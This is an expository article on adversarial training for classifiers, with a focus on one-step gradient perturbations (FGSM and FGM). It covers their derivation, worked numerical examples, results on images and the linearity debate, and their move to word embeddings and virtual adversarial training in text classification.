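# Adversarial training by a linear approximation of the worst case, and its use in language processing

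## What adversarial training of a text model means

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, while keeping the correct answer as the target. It grew out of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model gets wrong although they differ only slightly from ordinary ones. In the first famous cases for neural networks, in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network had labelled correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. The network then labelled all of them "ostrich". In language processing, the term also covers generative adversarial networks and domain-adversarial training, in which two parts of a system train against each other without adversarial examples. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, rightly treats this as a separate idea.

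### From words to a probability, a loss and a gradient

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the three-word review "dessert was great" and the classes positive, negative and neutral. The first step is a table lookup. Every word in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a large table of numbers, and that row, usually a few hundred real numbers long, is the word's embedding. The simplest classifier of this kind averages the three embeddings into a single vector $x$ and then computes

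$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad z = Uh, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(z).$$

The model's parameters, written $\theta$, are the matrices $W$ and $U$, the vector $b$, and the embeddings if training adjusts them too. The function $\sigma$ is applied to each number and is non-linear; without it, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The vector $z$ holds one raw score per class. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. In the textbook's example with six classes, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01.

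Averaging discards word order, so stronger models replace it with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, or with transformers, which came later. All of these models use the table to turn words into embeddings, and every step after that is arithmetic on real numbers.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. For classification, it is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is −log 0.74, or about 0.30, if the fifth class is correct, and about 4.6 if the sixth is correct.

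Training uses the gradient of the loss to reduce it. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives, which give how fast the loss changes as each number changes. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy function, $L = c(a + 2b)$. At $a = 3$, $b = 1$, $c = -2$, $L$ is −10 and its derivative with respect to $b$ is −4, so raising $b$ by 0.01 changes $L$ to −10.04. The backpropagation algorithm computes all such derivatives in one backward pass, from the loss through each operation to its inputs.

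Ordinary training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters and takes a small step downhill. The backward pass can also continue to the embeddings of a particular text while the parameters stay fixed. This gives a second gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each number in each word's embedding rose a little. Adversarial training uses this second gradient because a step along it makes the text harder for the model. In the averaging classifier, all three words of "dessert was great" receive the same gradient, a third of the gradient for the average. In a recurrent network or a transformer, the gradient generally differs from word to word, and *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses its size at each word to rank the words by how much they matter to the answer.

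### The min-max objective

The usual formal statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for images and traced its form back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. For text, let $s_n$ be the embeddings of the $n$-th training text placed end to end, $y_n$ its correct class, $r$ a perturbation (a small change added to $s_n$) and $\varepsilon$ the radius, the largest size a perturbation may have. The aim is then

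$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, s_n + r,\, y_n).$$

The inner maximisation is the problem an attacker faces, which is to find, for each text, the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the problem of training against that attacker, which is to find the parameters that minimise the average of these worst losses over the $N$ texts.

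The formula is attractive because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the worst loss on a text is small, the loss is small for every perturbation within the radius, whatever method produced it. The guarantee covers only the permitted set, and a change outside it can raise the loss by any amount. Many practitioners minimise a slightly different quantity, the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained this way in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, as did Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

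Which perturbations a radius allows depends on how we measure their size. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the two-number perturbation (0.3, −0.4) it is 0.5. The max norm is the largest absolute value, here 0.4. A radius of $\varepsilon = 0.4$ therefore allows this perturbation under the max norm but not under the L2 norm. In two dimensions, the L2 norm allows a disc and the max norm allows the square around it, so the difference is modest.

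The max norm and the L2 norm of a perturbation can differ greatly in the high dimensions typical of text. The movie reviews that Miyato and colleagues used averaged 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so a perturbation of an average review has about 61,000 coordinates. If every coordinate shifts by $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has a max norm of $\varepsilon$ but an L2 norm of about $247\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues used the max norm, like much of the work on images. Work on text more often uses L2, so the two sets of radii are not comparable.

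### Why nobody solves the inner problem exactly

A neural network's non-linear layers can give the loss many peaks over the permitted region. When a search has climbed one of them, there is no general way to tell whether a higher one exists elsewhere among the 61,000 dimensions. Climbing would reach the worst case if the loss had only one peak. If the loss were a linear function of the perturbation, the steepest direction would be the same everywhere, and a formula would give the worst case.

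Miyato and colleagues call the exact solution intractable, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three ways to treat the inner problem: exact combinatorial optimisation, convex relaxation, and local search along the gradient. Convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one and yields a provable upper bound on the worst loss. Local search yields only a lower bound, because it finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one.

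Training has to estimate the worst-case perturbation for every example, repeatedly as the parameters change, so in practice it mostly relies on gradient search. The version that needs the least computation is the single step that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Because gradient search may miss the worst case, training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The loss can be low at the perturbations a weak search finds and still be high at one it missed.

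Mądry and colleagues have some evidence that this worry is less serious than it sounds, at least when the search takes many steps. They restarted a multi-step gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. The experiment used small image datasets and the max norm, and it cannot rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient search does not find, as they acknowledge. It also gives no direct evidence about a one-step search.

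### Words admit no small change

An image is a grid of numbers, and a pixel's brightness can change by as little as a thousandth. A word is instead a choice from a list, and one standard way to represent it numerically is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. Moving the 1 gives a different word. "Great" can become "good" or "grape", but no word lies one per cent of the way from "great" to either, so there is no small step to take along the gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names this discreteness as a main difficulty in language in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, along with the requirement that an altered text preserve the meaning of the original.

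One response is to search over whole words. Yoo and Qi calculate that a text of $N$ words, each with $M$ acceptable substitutes, has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. For a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word, that is about 3.7 quadrillion. Attack algorithms therefore search heuristically, but finding a single adversarial example can still take tens of thousands of runs of the model.

The other response, which Miyato and colleagues introduced, is to perturb the embeddings of the words instead of the words themselves. An embedding is a point in a continuous space, so it can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and the methods built for images also work here. But a perturbed embedding of "great" is generally not the embedding of any word, so the perturbed review can't be written as text.

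Miyato and colleagues scaled their embeddings so that each coordinate had a variance of 1 across the training text, and found that an L2 radius of 5, shared among all the words of a review, worked very well. Spread evenly over an average review, a perturbation of this size changes each coordinate by about 0.02. Two words picked at random from the same text are typically about 23 apart (the square root of 2 × 256), so replacing one word with an unrelated one typically produces a change more than four times the radius. Synonyms are closer together, but the method doesn't ensure that they are within the radius.

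### Regulariser or defence

People have wanted two things from adversarial training, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first is better performance on ordinary data. A network with millions of parameters can fit chance patterns in its training set that do not hold elsewhere, and a regulariser is anything added to training to counter this. Adversarial training can act as a regulariser because it penalises a model whose output changes a lot when its input changes slightly. The measure of success is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly, or equivalently test error, the share it labels incorrectly. On the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB, a collection of movie reviews labelled positive or negative, Miyato and colleagues report that adversarial training cut the error from 7.39% to 6.21%, which means 295 more reviews labelled correctly.

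The second aim is defence: the model should keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input on purpose, as a spammer does to get past a filter. This is measured by accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs the model still gets right when an attack algorithm alters them within fixed limits. Language researchers often report the attack success rate instead, as Yoo and Qi do for attacks on 1,000 test texts. If the attack targets only texts that the model originally labels correctly, either figure can be calculated from the other and the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs. For example, a clean accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 40% give an accuracy under attack of 54%. Accuracy under attack can therefore rise simply because clean accuracy rose, even if the attack succeeds just as often, so a test of defence needs both numbers.

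It also needs a description of the attacker. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit queries and observe the answers, and a gray-box attacker falls between the two. Accuracy can differ greatly between white-box and black-box attacks. The best CIFAR10 image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attacker and 64% against weaker black-box attacks. In text, a white-box attacker can compute the gradient at the embeddings and use it to choose which words to change, but must still submit words if the service accepts only text.

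Accuracy under attack is measured against one attack at one strength, and a stronger search can only lower it. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked good against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Tamber and colleagues allowed their attacks up to 512 editing steps, with 256 candidate texts at each, and found that smaller searches could make models look more robust than they were. Measured accuracy also depends on how strictly the test requires altered texts to keep their original meaning. Yoo and Qi attribute the low attack success rates in their own tests to strict filters on which altered texts counted as acceptable.

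Accuracy on clean inputs and resistance to attack need not improve together. NIST, drawing largely on research on images, reports that adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but on IMDB the training raised it. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Tamber and colleagues perturb embeddings with one gradient step in models that score texts for search engines and for training chatbots. They report the quality of the scores and the resistance to attack as separate results.

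Resistance also tends to be specific to the type of attack. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used during training. A model trained on perturbed embeddings is therefore strengthened against small shifts in embedding space. It may or may not also resist word replacements, and its accuracy on clean text does not show whether it does.

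## 2014–2015: one gradient step replaces the worst-case search

The first method for finding adversarial examples was far too slow to run inside a training loop. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed a slightly different problem from the inner maximisation. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes a network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$. They could not compute this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised

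$$c\,\|r\| + L(\theta,\, x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel of $x + r$ within its legal range. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pulls the network towards the wrong label. They did this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that needs many forward and backward passes through the network, and they repeated the minimisation for different values of $c$.

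In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later timed this search on a laptop. It took more than 4 seconds per image for a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. At that speed, one pass through the training set would take over 66 hours, and training needs many passes. A single gradient step took 20 milliseconds per image, or 20 minutes per pass.

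Szegedy and his co-authors trained a small network on adversarial examples by keeping a pool of them and continually replacing part of it. The test error on MNIST fell below 1.2%. Networks of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers. The experiments, which they called preliminary, already used adversarial training as a regulariser, but they had no way to find the perturbations with little computation.

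### Deriving the step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula. To derive it, hold the parameters and the correct label fixed and write the loss as a function of the input alone. Taylor's theorem expands it around $r = 0$:

$$L(x + r) = L(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. The linear approximation drops the Hessian term and everything after it. Since $L(x)$ does not depend on $r$, the inner maximisation shrinks to

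$$\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \; g^\top r.$$

This problem has no false peaks to get stuck on, and its solution depends only on the norm.

Under the max norm, each coordinate of $r$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The sum $g^\top r = \sum_i g_i r_i$ is therefore largest when every $r_i$ has full size and the same sign as $g_i$:

$$r = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top r = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1.$$

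This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Under the L2 norm, $g^\top r$ equals the length of $g$ times the length of $r$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best $r$ points along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g^\top r = \varepsilon \|g\|_2.$$

This is the fast gradient method (FGM), the form usually used for text. It moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, whereas FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount, however little the loss depends on it.

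Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both from one formula that covers every $p$-norm:

$$r_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

With $p = 2$ the exponent is 1 and the formula gives FGM. As $p$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and only the signs of the gradient remain, which gives FGSM. As $p$ falls to 1, the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient. In every case the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the $p$-norm, defined as the largest value of $g^\top v$ over all $v$ with a $p$-norm of at most 1. The short proof in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) consists of little more than that definition.

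For the L2 step, the neglected second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\hat{g}^\top H \hat{g}$, where $\hat{g}$ is the gradient scaled to length 1. This term grows with the square of the radius $\varepsilon$, while the predicted rise in loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The approximation is therefore good when the radius is small enough, but how small depends on the network's curvature, and the formula alone can't be used to tell when the radius is too large.

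### A worked example

For example, a classifier with weights $w = (1, -2, 2, 0)$ gives the input $x = (1, 0, 0.5, 1)$ the linear score $w^\top x = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2$. The correct label is +1, for which the logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss for two classes) is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, or 0.127 here.

The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is $-0.119\,w$, where 0.119 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The length of $w$ is 3, so the gradient has length 0.358. An L2 step with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is then

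$$r = -0.5 \cdot \frac{w}{3} \approx (-0.167,\; 0.333,\; -0.333,\; 0).$$

It lowers the score by $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, to 0.5. The linear approximation predicts a loss of $0.127 + 0.5 \times 0.358 = 0.306$, but the true loss is 0.474.

| Step | Score after the step | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| L2, ε = 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.306 | 0.474 |
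| Max norm, ε = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.425 | 0.974 |

The linear approximation gives the exact worst-case direction. The loss depends on the input only through the score and rises whenever the score falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the score most, which for a linear score is a step along $-w$. But the approximation underestimates how much the loss rises, because the loss gets steeper as the score falls. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it predicts only about half of the true rise. Adding the second-order term, 0.118 here, brings the prediction to 0.424, which is much closer but still too low. The max-norm step has the same nominal radius but an L2 length of 0.87, and it pushes the score below zero, so the model gets the label wrong.

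This exactness holds for linear classifiers in general. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use it to remove the inner maximisation for any decreasing convex loss. The loss is then applied to the correct label's score minus the radius times a norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point out that search methods that outperform FGSM in deep networks therefore do not improve on it in linear models. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the input moves, so both the direction and the size are approximate.

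The linear approximation can also fail in linear regression with squared error. *SOAR* (2020) works through a case where the first-order expansion misses a term in $\varepsilon^2$ and the second-order expansion gives the worst-case loss exactly. If the model fits a training point perfectly, the gradient of the loss there is zero, so the linear approximation predicts no increase in loss, even though perturbing the input would still cause an error.

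### A penalty on the size of the gradient

Putting the optimal perturbation back into the training objective gives

$$\min_\theta \; L(x) + \varepsilon \|g\|_q,$$

averaged over the training examples. To first order, then, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on how strongly the loss reacts to the input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the matching result for training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs, where the weight of the penalty is $\varepsilon/2$. For the L2 norm they identify the penalty with double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on unseen data, long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. That ancestry makes it less surprising that a method built around an attacker can help on ordinary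 data.

The penalty also takes little computation, because a second ordinary backward pass supplies its effect to first order. Differentiating $\|g\|_q$ directly with respect to the parameters would require second derivatives. Adversarial training avoids them by computing $r$ first and then treating it as a constant. To first order, the parameter gradient at the perturbed input is the clean gradient plus the derivative of $g^\top r$ with $r$ held fixed. For the optimal $r$, that derivative equals $\varepsilon$ times the derivative of $\|g\|_q$.

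An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. An adversarial update takes two of each, one pair at $x$ to obtain $g$ and another at $x + r$. According to Lyu and colleagues, this roughly doubles the training time. Computing $g$ also requires the correct label, a requirement that virtual adversarial training later removed.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well the gradient penalty describes real adversarial training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, some with adversarial examples and some with the explicit penalty. At matching strengths, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Networks trained with a seven-step search gave nearly the same results. The attacks moved each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, so this is good evidence for the first-order account at small radii, where a linear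 approximation should do best. Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, so the penalty controls the model's sensitivity less well on inputs it has not seen.

### Results on images

Goodfellow and colleagues first used FGSM as an attack. On MNIST they chose $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy to read. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%.

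The step is nonetheless a crude way to find the smallest change that fools a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose own method linearises the network repeatedly, report that FGSM needed perturbations about five times as large as theirs. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM, because it measures L2 length, while FGSM is the optimal linear step under the max norm. They also used a single $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so many images were perturbed more than necessary. But part of the gap is real, because a single step cannot correct its direction along the way.

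For training, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mix of the clean and perturbed losses,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\; y\big),$$

and recomputed the perturbation at every update so that it always targeted the current parameters. The equal weighting was their first guess, and they did not tune it. In a maxout network that already used dropout, the test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten images out of 10,000.

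They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With it, the error on clean held-out images levelled off, so they used the error on perturbed held-out images to decide when to stop. Four of the five final runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, averaging 0.782%. That is about 36 fewer misclassified images than at 1.14%, though some of the improvement may be due to the new stopping rule. They describe the result as the best reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but statistically indistinguishable from an earlier method's 0.79%.

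Lyu and colleagues applied the L2 step to the same task and reached an error of 0.78% with the original maxout design. In a convolutional network, which does use the arrangement of the pixels, the error was 0.45% without adversarial training, 0.41% with FGSM and 0.39% with the L2 step. The last two results differ by only two test images, which is too few to rank the two norms. On CIFAR-10, a small network's error fell from 12.93% to 12.28%. Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only against random Gaussian noise, so their results support using adversarial training as a regulariser but are little evidence that it works as a defence.

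Goodfellow and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence, where it had a much larger effect than on clean images. It reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network had an error of 19.6% on examples made for the original network, and the original had an error of 40.9% on examples made for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so rejecting uncertain answers would not catch most of them.

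They also tested whether training with random noise would give the same protection. One control network trained on images with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added to each pixel at random, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly between those limits. Their errors on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, practically the same as without any protection. Random noise is weaker because its changes mostly cancel. If a unit gives weights of equal size $m$ to all 784 pixels, random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$ typically change its total by about $28\,\varepsilon m$ (28 is the square root of 784), while shifts that all push the same way change it by $784\,\varepsilon m$, or 28 times as much. The control results are the best evidence in the 2014 experiments that the benefit comes from the gradient direction rather than from added variety in the training data.

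The 17.9% figure has a serious limitation, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. During single-step training, a model can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step searches, a failure that researchers later named catastrophic overfitting.

### The dispute over the linear explanation

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues presented the formula as part of a larger argument that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and his co-authors had earlier described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" near ordinary inputs, perhaps scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, and a common guess was that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks produced them.

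The argument starts with a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, where the weights have average size $m$. Shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With enough inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large one, even without any non-linearity. Neural networks consist largely of such sums, and their designers keep the non-linear parts close to linear because that makes training easier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later corrected the growth rate. Typical weights shrink as the number of inputs rises, so vulnerability grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$.

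Goodfellow and colleagues had some evidence for the thesis beyond the success of FGSM. When they moved an image farther along the gradient sign, the wrong answers persisted over a wide range, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to small pockets. The thesis could also explain why different models make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only near stored points, were both wrong, they chose the same class 54.3% of the time.

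Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. If they are right, linearity in many dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates their objection with classifiers of black-and-white images.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) made the most direct measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to find every border between regions along a straight line, and applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM example. The line crossed many regions, although on the strictest reading of the linear thesis both ends should lie in the same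 one. In one set of normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random line of the same length.

Crossing borders would matter little if the gradient stayed about the same, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the path to its adversarial example. The average error was above 250%. They conclude that the tangent plane describes the network poorly between those two points, which seems hard to dispute for the networks they tested.

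It is less clear how much of the broader thesis is wrong too. Goodfellow and colleagues also made the weaker claim that a perturbation only needs to point broadly along the gradient, which can hold even if a network's slope varies a good deal. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) defends approximate local linearity with plots in which the class boundaries around random CIFAR-10 images look nearly straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. A function can be both linear and robust if its slope is small, and the gradient penalty favors small slopes, so this finding need not contradict the "too linear" explanation. On this evidence, the size of the gradient seems to predict vulnerability better than linearity does.

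The question is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one of several theories and propose another. They estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a CIFAR-10 class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images, so every image lies close to every class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no widely accepted explanation. They propose superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can combine many small interferences.

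Gorton and Lewis nevertheless train their small test models with a one-step L2 attack and an equal mix of clean and perturbed losses, much as in 2014. They can do this because the training shortcut requires much weaker assumptions than the linear thesis. It uses the linear approximation only to choose the perturbation $r$. Training then minimises the network's actual loss on $x + r$, so an error in the predicted loss, such as the 0.306 in the worked example, does not enter the objective.

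The shortcut works only if the step raises the loss. If the loss is smooth and the gradient is not zero, a short enough step along the gradient always raises it. With a larger radius or a more sharply curved loss, the step can overshoot and even lower the loss.

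## 2016–2017: the method moves to word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow posted their paper in May 2016, and it appeared the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text model. In 2014 Goodfellow had helped devise the one-step perturbation for images, and in 2015 Miyato had helped devise a version that needs no labels. The new step was to apply both to word embeddings. The label-free version suited text because unlabelled text is abundant, while people have to write labels by hand.

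### One training step

For a labelled movie review, a training step in Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's method goes like this:

1. Look up the embedding of every word and rescale it to a standard spread.
2. Apply dropout, which here sets a random share of the numbers in the embeddings to zero.
3. Place the embeddings end to end to form $s$, run the network, and compute $g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s, \theta)$, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class $y$.
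4. Form the perturbation $r = -\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.
5. Run the network again on $s + r$, and add the loss there to the loss on $s$.
6. Adjust the parameters to lower the sum, treating $r$ as a constant.

Step 4 is the fast gradient method from 2014. The minus sign appears only because $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability, which falls as the loss rises.

The radius limits the perturbation of the whole review, which is divided among the words in proportion to the lengths of their gradients. Suppose the gradient has length 1 at "dessert", 2 at "was" and 6 at "great". The whole gradient then has length 6.4, and a radius of 5 gives the three words perturbations of length 0.78, 1.56 and 4.69. A short text also gets more perturbation per word than a long one. If the perturbation is spread evenly, a radius of 5 gives each word 0.32 in a review of 239 words and 1.12 in a snippet of 20.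 This is one reason to tune the radius separately for each dataset, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did. The only other setting they tuned was the dropout rate.

They applied dropout before the perturbation because that order worked best in their trials. The gradient is then computed on the review after dropout, which is the input the network receives. For very long reviews, they perturbed only the first and last 400 words.

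Treating the perturbation $r$ as a constant saves computation and also seems to work better. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) tried including the derivative of $r$ with respect to the parameters, but this derivative was so volatile that the training no longer regularised effectively.

### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

An image has a fixed range of brightness, but a model learns its own embeddings, so training can reduce the effect of a perturbation by making the embeddings larger. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. The predictions and the loss on clean text stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the embeddings is now a tenth as long, so a perturbation of length 5 raises the loss only about a tenth as much. The gradient penalty shrinks, even though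 the classifier is exactly as sensitive to a change of words as before.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow close the loophole by replacing each embedding $v_k$ with

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \,(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2,$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts and the operations apply to each coordinate separately. However large the raw embeddings grow, each coordinate of the normalised ones has mean 0 and variance 1 over running text.

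The weighting by frequency matters because most words in a vocabulary are rare. If every word counted equally, thousands of rare words could keep the average variance at 1 while the embeddings of the few hundred words that make up most of any review grew very large. A perturbation of fixed size would then have little effect on those common words.

Normalisation by itself did not improve accuracy. Without adversarial training, the error on IMDB was 7.33% before normalisation and 7.39% after it.

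### Training without labels

The adversarial perturbation pushes the model away from the correct class, so computing it requires the label. Virtual adversarial training asks instead how far a perturbation can move the model's output from where it was. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output on the clean text, $p$, and the output on the perturbed text, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}.$$

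The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a perturbation moves a review from 90% positive to 70% positive, the divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.3)$, or about 0.116. Virtual adversarial training searches for the perturbation within the radius that makes the divergence largest, then trains the model to reduce it. It is called "virtual" because the model's own current output takes the place of the label.

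The linear approximation is no help here. Write $D(r)$ for the divergence between the outputs at $s$ and at $s + r$. It is zero at $r = 0$ and can't be negative, so $r = 0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. A single gradient step from the clean text would have no direction to go in. The first term of the Taylor expansion that does not vanish is the second-order one:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

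where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$. Among all perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, the one that maximises this expression points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor; the dominant one has the largest factor.) The maximum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue.

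For an IMDB review of average length, $H$ would have about 3.7 billion entries. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues avoid computing it with two standard tricks. Power iteration starts with a random unit vector $d$ and multiplies it by $H$. We can write $d$ as a sum of eigenvectors, $\sum_i c_i u_i$, so that

$$Hd = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i u_i.$$

The multiplication enlarges the dominant part most, and after enough repetitions only that part matters. The product $Hd$ does not require $H$ itself, because it is the rate at which the gradient of $D$ changes along $d$. With a tiny step $\xi$,

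$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi},$$

since the gradient at zero vanishes. Scaling the result to length $\varepsilon$ removes $\xi$ from the denominator, and with a single iteration the perturbation is

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla D(\xi d).$$

This is almost the fast gradient method, except that it uses the gradient of the divergence, computed at a point a tiny random step away from the text.

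One power iteration seems to be enough. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, tried one, two and four iterations on CIFAR-10 photographs with 4,000 labels and got error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. They infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the next, but warn that other data and models might need more iterations.

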